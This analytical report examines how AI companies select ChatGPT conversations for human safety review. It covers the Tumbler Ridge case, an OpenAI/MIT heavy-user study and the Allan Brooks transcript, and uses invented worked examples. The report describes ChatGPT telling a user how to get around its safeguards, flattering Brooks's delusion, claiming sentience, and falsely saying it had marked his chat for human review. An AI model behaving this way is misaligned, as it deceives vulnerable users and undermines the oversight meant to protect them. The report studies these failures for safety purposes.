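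Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February 2026 (O'Leary, 2026). She wrote that an automated system detected the account, and that human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether the company should refer the user to the police. OpenAI closed the account for a violation but did not contact the police because it had not found "credible and imminent planning" of violence.

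Staff disagreed about that decision. The Wall Street Journal reported that the user had described scenes of gun violence over several days and that about a dozen employees discussed what to do, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. Some saw the messages as warnings of a real attack and urged senior managers to contact Canadian police, but the managers decided against it.

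Victims' families and the province of British Columbia have since sued, and the plaintiffs give differing accounts of who made the decision. Bond (2026) reported in NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that some plaintiffs blame OpenAI's global affairs team, which the company denies. British Columbia alleges that chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders overruled the safety staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). The plaintiffs in a complaint covered by EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* allege that two recommendations to refer the account were rejected. These are allegations, and OpenAI has asked the courts to dismiss the suits.

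On 10 February 2026 the user, who was 18, shot her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed an educational assistant and five students at her former school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and took her own life.

OpenAI learned only after her name became public that she had used a second ChatGPT account. The company's system for recognising banned users who return had missed her. OpenAI then gave the second account to the police. O'Leary does not say when the user opened it or what she wrote there.

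### Where the process failed

Two months after the letter, OpenAI described its review process in more detail in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). By the company's account, automated tools first flag an account or conversation. Trained staff then read the flagged material alongside the surrounding conversation and any pattern of behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, find a violation or escalate it. Investigators look more deeply at the few cases that show signs of serious real-world harm and rate the overall risk using structured criteria, which the company does not list. If they find an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police.

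The process may have differed in June 2025, but the events fit these stages fairly well.

| Stage | First account | Second account |
|---|---|---|
| Automated detection | Flagged in June 2025 | Not recognised as a banned user's |
| Contextual review | Violation found, account banned | Not reached |
| Deeper investigation | About a dozen staff discussed it | Not reached |
| Police referral | Managers decided against it | Only after the attack |

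Selection worked for the first account. Out of hundreds of millions of users, the system picked this one for review by people who could act, and some of them recognised the danger. The case went no further because of the referral criteria or the way managers applied them. With the second account, OpenAI failed at the start by not linking it to the person it had banned.

The second failure comes partly from reviewing accounts one at a time, which makes a banned user who returns look like a new user with a clean history. If a company can link the new account to the old one, it can put the new account in the highest-risk stratum and always have someone read its transcripts. But to do this, it has to keep some identifying information about the people it has banned.

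A dangerous account has to pass every stage before the police hear of it. Let $d$ be the share of dangerous accounts that the automated system flags, $r$ the share of those that reviewers escalate, and $f$ the share of the escalated ones that the company refers. Then

$$\text{coverage} = d \times r \times f$$

Suppose the system flags 80% of dangerous accounts, reviewers escalate 90% of those, and managers refer half of the escalated accounts to the police. The police hear about 36% of all dangerous accounts. Improving detection to 90% would raise that share to 40.5%. Keeping detection at 80% but referring 90% of escalated accounts would raise it to about 65%, without anyone reading more chats. These figures are invented, but they show why a company should find out which stage loses the most cases before it adjusts the classifier.

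One case can't show which stage that is. People know about this account because its owner later killed people. An unknown number of other users also described gun violence in 2025 and hurt nobody, and reviewers in June 2025 had to tell her apart from them without knowing what would happen.

Outsiders may soon be better able to judge how hard that was. A federal judge refused in December 2026 to seal all of the user's chats and allowed only narrow redactions, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). OpenAI said in its motion to dismiss that ChatGPT had refused her over 1,800 times and suggested professional help over 500 times. A company can count each account's refusals without anyone reading the chats, so the count could help rank accounts for review, though crime novelists and people testing the model's limits would also rank high.

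The magazine Mother Jones reported in September 2026 that ChatGPT had also told the user how to get around its safeguards. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) covered the federal government's response. Wording that gets past the safeguards could also lower the score that selects chats for review.

### New criteria and a promise about thresholds

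OpenAI has changed the rule that kept it from referring the first case to police. In August 2025, the company wrote that reviewers could refer a case to police over an "imminent threat" of serious physical harm to others. O'Leary wrote that mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases, and that the criteria allow for a risk of imminent violence even when a user has not discussed the target, means and timing. She wrote that under the new rules, OpenAI would refer to police the account it banned in June 2025.

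O'Leary dates the work with experts to "several months" before her letter, and the attack was only 16 days before it. If the new criteria were already in force by early February, rereading the accounts banned under the old ones might have led OpenAI to this user before the attack. She does not mention OpenAI doing this. It would have taken fairly little work, because the company had already found these accounts and judged them to be in violation, and it could have started with the ones its staff had argued about.

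O'Leary also promised that OpenAI would periodically reassess the thresholds its automated systems use to detect possible violent activity. Reassessing them would not have changed the outcome for the first account, which the system flagged. It might have helped with the second account if its chats scored just below the threshold, but OpenAI has not said whether they did.

Mistakes at the referral stage are also hard for a company to notice. OpenAI can learn from successful ban appeals where its reviewers were too strict, but nobody appeals a decision not to contact the police. The company learns of such a mistake if the user later seriously harms someone, or if a second reviewer rereads a random sample of closed cases.

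### What 200 referrals can tell an outsider

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to a company post of 30 October cited in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). That is a little over two a day, or about one for every five million users.

The post gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so readers can't tell whether referrals are rising. Even a rise would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that more users are planning violence, or that OpenAI has more users, looser criteria, lower thresholds or more reviewers.

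The count is also a weak measure of how well the review works, because two companies could publish the same figure but have very different results.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts flagged | 2,000 | 200,000 |
| Accounts reviewed | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Reviewed but not referred | 1,800 | 19,800 |
| Referred to police | 200 | 200 |
| Referrals that proved well founded | 150 | 20 |

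Both companies made 200 referrals, but 75% of Company A's were well-founded, compared with 10% of Company B's. Company A's reviewers found a well-founded case in 7.5% of the accounts they read, and Company B's in 0.1%. Company B also has 180,000 flagged accounts that nobody has opened. An outsider who knows only the number of referrals can't work out any of these differences.

The table still doesn't give either company's coverage, because it doesn't show how many dangerous accounts each failed to refer. Suppose Company A draws 300 of its 1,800 unreferred accounts at random, has experts reread them, and finds three that should have gone to the police. Each sampled account represents six unreferred accounts, so Company A missed an estimated 18 cases. It therefore referred about 150 of the 168 dangerous accounts that its reviewers had read, or 89%. To estimate its coverage among all users,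 it would also have to sample accounts the classifier never flagged.

In the post, OpenAI claimed that its referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news reports. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida, and the other was about a farmer in Brazil accused of spending two months telling ChatGPT how he meant to kill his eight-year-old son and attack the police. He denies guilt. Two examples that OpenAI chose can't show what share of its referrals disrupt violent plots.

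OpenAI may publish more figures in its Community Safety Report, which it has promised for early 2027. The report will cover July to December 2026 and be updated every six months. OpenAI says the report will address how effective its safeguards are and include relevant data, but Rijo points out that the company has not committed to particular metrics. The numbers flagged, reviewed, dismissed, banned and referred would let readers follow cases through the process. An estimate of how many cases reviewers wrongly dismissed would be even more useful, but OpenAI would have to reread some of the dismissed cases to produce one.

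### How much the reviewers can read

OpenAI has said little about the size of its review team. In *Helping people when they need it most*, the August 2025 post that mentioned police referrals, the company wrote that "a small team" reviews the chats of users who are planning to harm others. The Pulitzer Center investigation *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that must go through millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with the disturbing ones.

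When reviewers can't keep up, urgent cases wait. Suppose the system flags 1,200 accounts a day and the team can read 1,000. After a month the backlog is 6,000, so an account flagged then waits six days if reviewers work in order of arrival. That may be acceptable for spam, but it is far too long if someone is planning an attack this weekend. Reading the highest scores first shortens the wait for the most blatant chats, but reviewers may then never reach accounts just above the threshold, so the team's limited capacity in effect raises the threshold.

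The demands on reviewers have also grown. A New York Times reconstruction, carried by Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, describes a period when OpenAI's investigators looked for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but did not yet search chats for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Human reviewers now help the company decide whether to alert parents that a teenager may be in acute distress. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar service, also using trained reviewers, for adults who name a friend or relative for the company to notify. If the same people do all this work, they have less time for threats of violence with each new service.

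Some newer measures don't require a person to read the chat. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after this happens several times, according to *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026). Pausing the account stops the conversation, but a person still has to read it to find out whether the user is dangerous.

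About a dozen employees knew of the case, which is far more attention than most flagged accounts can get. A shortage of reviewers therefore does not seem to explain the June 2025 decision.

### Whether to lower the thresholds

The main objection to flagging more chats after a missed case is that would-be attackers are so rare that even a slightly lower threshold flags many more harmless people. Suppose 1,000 of a billion users are planning serious violence in a given quarter. A detector that flags 90% of them and one in 10,000 of everyone else would flag 900 dangerous users and about 100,000 harmless ones. Lowering the threshold to flag 95% of the dangerous users and one in 2,000 of the others would raise those numbers to 950 and about 500,000.

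The lower threshold catches 50 more dangerous users, but reviewers also open the chats of 400,000 more harmless people, or 8,000 for each extra case. At ten minutes an account, that would take about 130 more full-time reviewers. If they wrongly referred one in a thousand of those people, the police would receive 400 mistaken reports a quarter, about twice as many referrals as OpenAI now makes in total.

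A mistaken report can do serious damage. In the Brazilian case, OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody before his release in August 2026 with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The accusation may be true, but if the lawyer is right, investigators could not see whether the chatbot had prompted or encouraged what he wrote, or whether the exchange was fiction.

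The prospect of police referral also affects other users. In August 2025, OpenAI disclosed that reviewers could pass chats to the police. The technology site Futurism called this an admission "buried" in a long post about mental health, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Scanning Users' ChatGPT Conversations and Reporting Content To Police*. People talk to chatbots about violence because they write fiction, follow the news, fear someone or are frightened by their own thoughts. Some will stop if they expect a stranger to read those chats and perhaps call the police. Those frightened by their own thoughts might then lose a chatbot that would have urged them to get help.

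These objections apply more strongly to lowering the detection threshold than to widening the referral criteria. OpenAI's staff had already read the Tumbler Ridge user's chats, so the intrusion on her privacy had already happened. Referring her would have required a different judgment about one person. With wider criteria, a company will refer more innocent people to the police, but it can limit that by having experts examine each contested case, which is feasible for hundreds of cases but impossible for hundreds of thousands.

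It would also be hard to tell whether lowering the threshold was worthwhile. In the invented example, only 50 of the roughly 400,000 newly flagged users are dangerous. If reviewers read a thousand of these accounts at random, they would have about a 12% chance of finding at least one dangerous user. To reassess its thresholds as promised, OpenAI would therefore have to measure something more common than planned attacks, such as violations of its rules on violence or cases that a reviewer would escalate.

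The courts may end up setting some of these rules. British Columbia has asked for an order changing how OpenAI handles chats that could lead to violence. In its December 2026 motion, OpenAI argued that it does not share a psychotherapist's duty to warn when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. A therapist has a few dozen patients and knows them, while OpenAI has a billion users and knows most of them only through what they type. If such a duty applied only to threats a reviewer had seen, a company could reduce its legal risk by reviewing fewer chats.

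## Selection by usage volume: the OpenAI and MIT study of heavy users

A company can also choose accounts for review by how much people use the product. This takes only a count of messages, which works in any language and doesn't depend on a classifier recognising the harm. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab selected users this way to study emotional attachment to the chatbot. They assumed that people who used ChatGPT for emotional reasons would be common among its heaviest users.

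### How the researchers chose heavy users

The study began in late 2024 and covered Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. Each day, OpenAI ranked users by how many voice messages they had sent. Anyone in the top 1,000 joined the "power user" group and stayed in it until the study ended, so one day of heavy use was enough to qualify. The comparison group was a random sample of voice users. Because people joined the power user group only once they were already heavy users, the researchers could not see how their heavy use began.

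The researchers then ran 25 automated classifiers over the transcripts. Five detected broad themes, such as loneliness or dependence, and twenty detected specific signs, such as a user seeking comfort or the chatbot using a pet name. OpenAI made about 36 million classifications of more than 3 million conversations, and nobody read the conversations. For each power user, the researchers calculated the share of conversations that triggered each classifier, so having many conversations did not in itself raise a person's score.

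OpenAI also showed both groups a short survey and received 4,076 responses, 1,743 of them from power users. The two groups gave similar answers. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, but most people in both groups did not. The survey was voluntary and appeared only on the website, although voice mode was at first available only on phones.

### A small group within the heavy users

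Power users triggered every classifier more often than the comparison group did, and they triggered some, such as the one for pet names, more than twice as often. That gain is modest compared with OpenAI's moderation experiment, where selecting texts partly by classifier score raised the share of harmful ones by a factor of 10 to 22. The two experiments looked for different things, but message volume seems to be a much weaker guide than classifier scores to what a given conversation contains.

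Phang and colleagues then looked at the roughly 6,000 power users who held more than 80% of their conversations in English. For most classifiers, the majority of these users triggered the classifier in fewer than 1% of their conversations. Frequent triggering occurred only among the top tenth, about 600 people, and a few of them triggered a classifier in more than half of their conversations.

The researchers made a separate ranking of heavy users for each classifier, based on how often they triggered it, so the top tenth in this finding is not the heaviest tenth of users. Emotional use was therefore concentrated in a small part of the heavy group, and a reviewer who opened a heavy user's chats at random would usually find very little of it.

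Phang and colleagues still recommend studying heavy users, because effects on so few people may not show up in an average or a sample of the whole platform. But emotional language isn't harm, and most people who tell a chatbot about a bad day don't need a safety team's attention. The study also can't show whether reading heavy users' chats would reveal problems that classifiers miss, because only classifiers analyzed the chats. The survey offers a partial check on the classifiers, since among about 400 people with both survey answers and mostly English conversations, those who called ChatGPT a friend triggered them more often.

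A change in a user's behaviour may be more useful for selection than their usage volume. The researchers fitted a line to each power user's daily share of triggering conversations, using only people with at least 14 days of use. Most lines were flat or falling, but those of a small group rose. A company could compare each user with their own past in this way and review the people whose share is rising. However, some lines will rise by chance, and the study did not establish whether the chatbot or events in people's lives caused the changes.

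### What the trial shows about cause

The same team ran a randomised trial to test for effects on users. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes it in detail. The team recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed the trial. Participants agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or free choice).

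The average participant spent 5.3 minutes a day with the chatbot, and the heaviest user spent nearly 28. People who spent more time ended the month lonelier, socialised less and reported more emotional dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But the researchers did not assign how much time each person spent with the chatbot. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have used it more and also become lonelier, without either causing the other. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show how the participants would have fared without one.

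The voice results show how self-selection can mislead. In OpenAI's ordinary traffic, voice conversations triggered most of the classifiers 3 to 10 times as often as text. When the researchers assigned voice or text at random, they found no clear sign that voice made users more emotional. They concluded that people looking for emotional contact tend to choose voice. These people may also choose to talk longer.

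Time spent was also fairly weakly correlated with the change in socialising (−0.217), accounting for less than 5% of the variation. People who socialised less at the start used the chatbot slightly more (a correlation of −0.09), so selecting by volume would slightly over-represent isolated people in a review. The platform data contain little else about who the heavy users were, because ChatGPT did not collect details such as gender.

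A company can use volume to select chats without knowing why heavy use and trouble are linked. If heavy users are more often in trouble for any reason, reading their chats will find more people in trouble. The cause matters when the company decides how to help them. OpenAI's safety researchers suggested prompting people in very long sessions to take a break, according to the New York Times reconstruction by Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and OpenAI didn't act on the idea until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users.

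Research from 2026 gives reasons not to rely on volume alone. Shi and Fang (2026) report in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that after 28 days of five-minute daily conversations about personal issues, people's preference for seeking support from humans fell by 10.3% and their preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Five minutes of use a day would not put anyone in a daily top 1,000. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, found that measures based on time spent did not match participants' own reports of dependence.

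What people use a chatbot for may matter more than how much they use it. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, for about a year. Sustained use for companionship predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being. Only 439 of the 1,182 participants answered the second survey, so the result depends partly on a statistical correction for dropouts.

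### Drawing conversations or drawing users

A company that samples conversations at random will read more from heavy users even if it doesn't select by volume. Suppose 100,000 people use a chatbot in a month, and the heaviest tenth hold 54 conversations each while everyone else holds 4. The heavy users then account for 540,000 of the 900,000 conversations, so about 60% of a uniform sample will come from them.

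The company could instead draw users at random and then one conversation from each. With $n$ users drawn from $N$, a conversation belonging to a user who has $m$ of them then has an inclusion probability of

$$\pi = \frac{n}{N} \times \frac{1}{m}$$

The two methods give very different samples of 1,000 conversations.

| | Draw conversations | Draw users, then one conversation each |
|---|---|---|
| Sample from heavy users | 600 | 100 |
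| Sample from other users | 400 | 900 |
| Chance that reviewers read a given heavy user | 5.8% | 1% |
| Chance that reviewers read any other given user | 0.44% | 1% |
| Weight of a heavy user's conversation | 900 | 5,400 |
| Weight of another user's conversation | 900 | 400 |

Sampling conversations directly works well for questions about conversations, such as how often the chatbot gives a harmful answer. Sampling users first spreads the intrusion on privacy evenly among them and gives a better picture of the typical user. Researchers can still estimate the total number of harmful conversations this way, but the uneven weights make that estimate less stable.

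Neither sample measures the share of users who had at least one harmful conversation. If one of a heavy user's 54 conversations was harmful, a reviewer who reads a single conversation at random will miss it 53 times out of 54. Reading everything from each selected user would solve this, but at an average of nine conversations per person, 1,000 slots would cover only about 111 people. Running classifiers over all of a selected user's conversations would take less human reading, because people would read only the flagged conversations and a few others chosen at random.

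Published research on chatbot use often samples text rather than users. OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* drew 1.58 million messages at random from over 1.1 million conversations, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*. A topic that makes up 2% of such a sample could come from 10% of users raising it occasionally or from a handful of users raising it all day.

To sample users first, rather than conversations, a company has to know which conversations belong to the same person. In the voice study, OpenAI linked conversations to users through internal identifiers. Microsoft's *Technical approach for classifying human-AI interactions at scale* describes running classifiers on hundreds of millions of sampled, anonymised Bing Chat conversations a week. If anonymising removes every user identifier, analysts can count conversations of a given type but not the people who had them.

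### How false flags build up

Heavy users also give a classifier more chances to be wrong about them. If it wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless conversations, and its errors are independent, the chance that a harmless user with $m$ conversations gets at least one false flag is

$$1 - (1-f)^m$$

At a false-flag rate of 0.1%, this gives:

| Conversations | Expected false flags | At least one | At least two |
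|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.02 | 2% | 0.02% |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18% | 1.7% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% | 26% |

The classifier is equally accurate for all three users. But if one flag is enough to open an account for review, a person with 1,000 harmless conversations is about 32 times as likely to have a stranger read their conversations as a person with 20. Requiring two flags would send far fewer people in both groups to review, but it would increase that ratio. If every conversation in the example above were harmless, this classifier would still flag about 885 accounts, and 59% of them would belong to the heaviest tenth of users.

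Phang and colleagues had the same problem with long conversations, where one false alarm on any message marked the whole conversation. They checked their results with an adjusted score, and the same method works for accounts. If $x$ of a user's $m$ conversations have flags, the company calculates the chance that a random draw of $K$ of them would include at least one flagged conversation:

$$1 - \frac{\binom{m-x}{K}}{\binom{m}{K}}$$

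With $K = 20$, a user with one flag in 20 conversations scores 1, and a user with one flag in 1,000 scores 0.02. In the trial, this kind of adjustment lowered the heaviest users' scores relative to everyone else's, but the general pattern remained, so false alarms probably don't explain the whole link between heavy use and emotional conversation.

The adjustment suits problems that recur, such as growing dependence. It is dangerous for harms where one conversation is enough, because a real attack plan would also score only 0.02 if it appeared once among 1,000 chats. For those harms, the company has to accept more false flags on heavy users, but it can limit the intrusion by having reviewers start with the flagged conversation instead of the whole account.

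Errors also aren't independent. A person who discusses the same violent subject every day may trigger the same false flag every day. Fewer than 63% of heavy users would then get a false flag, but some would get dozens, which a reviewer could mistake for a pattern of dangerous behaviour. Recording that a reviewer has already cleared the subject would spare such a user repeated reviews.

### Rates per user and per message

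The choice of unit also changes how common a problem looks. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the prevalence of three kinds of distress, both as a share of weekly active users and as a share of messages.

| Possible sign | Users | Messages | Users ÷ messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 7 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 3 |
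| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 0.03% | 5 |

The newsletter Platformer applied the user rates to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time. That gave 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million in each of the other two groups. These figures can't be added, because some people showed more than one sign.

The user rates are higher because one message is enough to count a person for the week, while most of that person's other messages may be about something else. The relation between the two rates is

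$$\text{message rate} = \text{user rate} \times a \times q$$

where $a$ is how many messages the affected users send compared with the average user, and $q$ is the share of their messages that show the sign. For emotional attachment, $a \times q$ is one fifth. If affected users write as much as everyone else, a fifth of their messages show attachment. If they write five times as much, only one message in 25 does. Reviewers would need to read far more of each person's chats in the second case, and OpenAI's two rates can't show which is closer to the truth.

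The two suicide rates use different definitions. The user rate covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message rate also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Under the broader definition, the user rate would probably be higher than 0.15%. heise's news article *ChatGPT* mistakenly gave the 0.15% as a share of conversations and multiplied it by the number of users to get 1.2 million conversations. One person in crisis may have several conversations in a week, so the number of conversations could be much larger.

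False flags could inflate all of these estimates, because the signs are so rare. If the average user sent 20 messages a week, a classifier that wrongly flagged one message in 29,000 could produce the entire 0.07% figure for psychosis and mania. OpenAI calls its numbers initial estimates that may change materially, and does not explain how it corrected them for false flags.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, still used OpenAI's October 2025 figures for emotional attachment. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), people use ChatGPT more often over time. This will make any later user rates harder to compare with the October figures. If each person sends 50% more messages per week, the share of users with at least one flagged message could rise by up to half, even if the share of messages that are flagged stays the same.

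## Selection by conversation length: the Allan Brooks transcript

Usage volume counts everything an account sends, whether in one conversation or hundreds. A company can also rank individual conversations by length, which again requires only a count, and have reviewers start with the longest. This method would very probably have selected the chats of Allan Brooks, a Canadian whose exchange with ChatGPT in May 2025 ran to more than a million words.

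### Three weeks in May

Brooks was 47, ran a small business and had no history of mental illness. According to a case summary by Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues, he began with thought experiments and came to believe he had discovered a world-changing mathematical formula. He kept asking whether the discovery was real, and ChatGPT reassured him more than fifty times. He eventually believed the formula could take down the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. ChatGPT urged him to warn the US National Security Agency and encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield.

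*An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the exchange took 300 hours over about three weeks, or some 14 hours a day. Brooks got free of the delusion with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini. According to a New York Times article excerpted by Longreads, Gemini could help because Brooks gave it the whole fantastical scenario in his first message, whereas he and ChatGPT had built it up piece by piece over many prompts.

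Steven Adler, a safety researcher who left OpenAI in late 2024, obtained the full transcript from Brooks and published an analysis that October. He ran some of the open-source classifiers that OpenAI and MIT developed to study emotional use. In a sample of 200 messages, the classifiers flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages for "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% for affirming his uniqueness, according to Zeff (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*.

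The sample's small size relative to the transcript matters little for behaviour this common. If Adler drew the messages at random and only half of them were ChatGPT's, the margin of error on the 85% would be about seven points. The lack of a comparison group matters more. ChatGPT also agrees with programmers whose code works, for example, so without knowing how often the same classifiers flag ordinary long chats, we can't tell from the two percentages how far Brooks's chats stood out.

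It is unclear whether OpenAI was running such classifiers on users' chats at the time. Adler told Nolan that the company had tools that could detect the problem, but that their signal was disconnected from the rest of its safety work.

### A false escalation and a misread report

When Brooks realised that the discovery was false, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know. ChatGPT replied that it would escalate the conversation for review, and a few hours later that the chat was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident". Both statements were false. ChatGPT had no means of starting a human review. Adler found the replies so adamant that he asked OpenAI whether it had added one, and the company confirmed that it had not. According to Landymore's *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*, ChatGPT also can't detect whether automatic systems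 have flagged a chat. False assurances like these could reduce the number of reports a company receives, because a user who thinks reviewers already have the chat has little reason to contact anyone else.

Brooks contacted OpenAI's support team anyway. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) quotes the exchange. Brooks described a severe psychological impact, said he feared for other users and offered the full transcripts. After some automated messages, support told him how to change the name ChatGPT called him and what it remembered about him. He asked support to escalate his case to the safety or legal team. Support next explained that chatbots make mistakes and suggested giving bad answers a thumbs-down.

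Allan Brooks identified the transcript himself and offered to send it to OpenAI, but support staff treated his message as a question about settings. A user report like his is at least as good as any sampling rule for finding a transcript that needs review.

### Why long chats may carry more risk

In the August 2025 post that mentioned police referrals, OpenAI also listed long conversations among the situations where its safeguards could fall short. *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* quotes the company's statement that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as the exchange grows. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages it might give an answthat the safeguards should have prevented.

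A chatbot generates each reply from the conversation so far, so its earlier agreement becomes part of the input for the next reply. Stanford HAI's *AI's Delusional Spirals and What to Do About Them* describes how this can escalate when a person presents a grandiose or paranoid idea and the model affirms it and helps elaborate it, without the pushback a friend or therapist would offer. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) reports that Hamilton Morrin and colleagues found a similar course in some of the 17 cases they collected from news articles, where people moved from practical use to a consuming fixation.

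The first of these reasons may have weakened since then. After an update in October 2025, OpenAI said its model was more than 95% reliable even in longer, more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* announced further changes to address risk that emerges over time. But Adler, quoted by Santa Clara University, has warned that companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them. A company that selects by length can check whether the first reason still holds by comparing the yield from long and short chats whenever it releases a new model.

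### The logs of nineteen users

The largest closely studied set of such transcripts comes from Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. They collected the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from a chatbot, many of them through a support group, for a total of 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The researchers read samples and drew up 28 codes, such as "the user expresses suicidal thoughts" or "the chatbot claims to be sentient". A language model then scored each message from 0 to 10 on how well it fitted a code, with the three preceding messages as context. The threshold for a match was 7 for most codes and 9 for those about self-harm and violence.

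To check the model, people labelled 560 messages, and it agreed with their majority verdict 77.9% of the time. Agreement was much worse for some codes, and the model did barely better than chance at judging whether the chatbot had misrepresented its abilities.

More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic (the paper's introduction puts it above 80%), and 21.2% misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. For selection by length, the most relevant result is a regression on how much of the conversation was still to come after each message. In outline, it has the form

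$$\log R = a + b\,c + g\,t + \text{error}$$

where $R$ is the number of messages remaining, $c$ is 1 if the message matches the code and 0 if not, and $t$ is the message's relative position in the conversation. The remainder is $e^b$ times as long after a message with the code as after one without it. For romantic interest, from either side, it was more than twice as long, and for chatbot claims of sentience more than 50% longer.

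The regression shows that romantic messages occur more in longer conversations, but it does not show that they keep people talking. In a conversation of $L$ messages, $R$ is about $L(1-t)$, so among messages at the same relative position, a larger $R$ can only mean a larger $L$. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that such topics could be a cause or a result of heavy engagement, and that safeguards may also weaken as a chat goes on.

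In the same logs, the median conversation had only 14 messages, while the average was 82. A rule that sent only conversations of more than 100 messages to review would therefore have skipped more than half the conversations of people who came to serious harm. It would have skipped a much smaller share of the text, because the shorter half of the conversations held at most 9% of the messages.

### What known victims can't show

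Everyone in the Stanford sample had reported harm, and the researchers left out logs without signs of delusion. Such a sample can show how common long chats are among victims, but a review team needs to know how common victims are among people with long chats. The two are related by

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{long}) = \frac{P(\text{long} \mid \text{harm}) \times P(\text{harm})}{P(\text{long})}$$

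Suppose 90% of people in a delusional crisis have a very long chat, and 0.07% of users are in such a crisis, based on OpenAI's estimate of the share of weekly users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If 10% of all users have a chat that long, about 0.6% of those with long chats are in crisis. If only 0.2% do, the figure is 32%. Length would be a poor signal in the first case but an excellent one in the second, and victims' logs don't show how common such chats are among all users.

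The way cases come to light probably exaggerates the role of length too. A three-week delusion with a million words of evidence attracts reporters and researchers, while someone who acted on one bad answer has a much shorter log to donate and may never connect the harm with the chatbot. Moore and colleagues do not claim that their codes can separate delusional chats from others, and they recommend the tool only for broad statistics or for filtering chats before people read them.

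A company could measure the link between chat length and harm directly by drawing chats at random from several length bands, having people judge them without knowing how the chats were selected, and comparing the rates of harm.

### Yield per hour

Long transcripts also use far more of the review budget. At 250 words a minute, a million words take about 67 hours to read. In that time, a reviewer could read 2,000 500-word chats. If one chat in a thousand is harmful, as in the earlier example of a million conversations, those 2,000 would contain two harmful chats on average. A reviewer who read the whole Brooks transcript would find only one, even if they knew beforehand that it was harmful.

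Yield counts every transcript as one unit, whatever its length. If a share $p$ of transcripts is harmful, each has $w$ words and the reviewer reads $v$ words a minute, then

$$\text{yield per hour} = \frac{60\,v\,p}{w}$$

Long chats are therefore worth reading in full only if the ratio of their rate of harm to that of short chats is greater than the ratio of their lengths. The table below compares three ways to use 40 hours of review time, with invented rates of harm. In the last column, the reviewer reads 3,000 words of each long chat and still recognises 80% of the harmful ones.

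| | Short chats in full | Long chats in full | Long chats in part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of chat (words) | 500 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Minutes per chat | 2 | 80 | 12 |
| Chats read | 1,200 | 30 | 200 |
| Share harmful | 0.1% | 5% | 5% |
| Harmful chats found | 1.2 | 1.5 | 8 |
| Yield per transcript | 0.1% | 5% | 4% |
| Yield per hour | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.2 |

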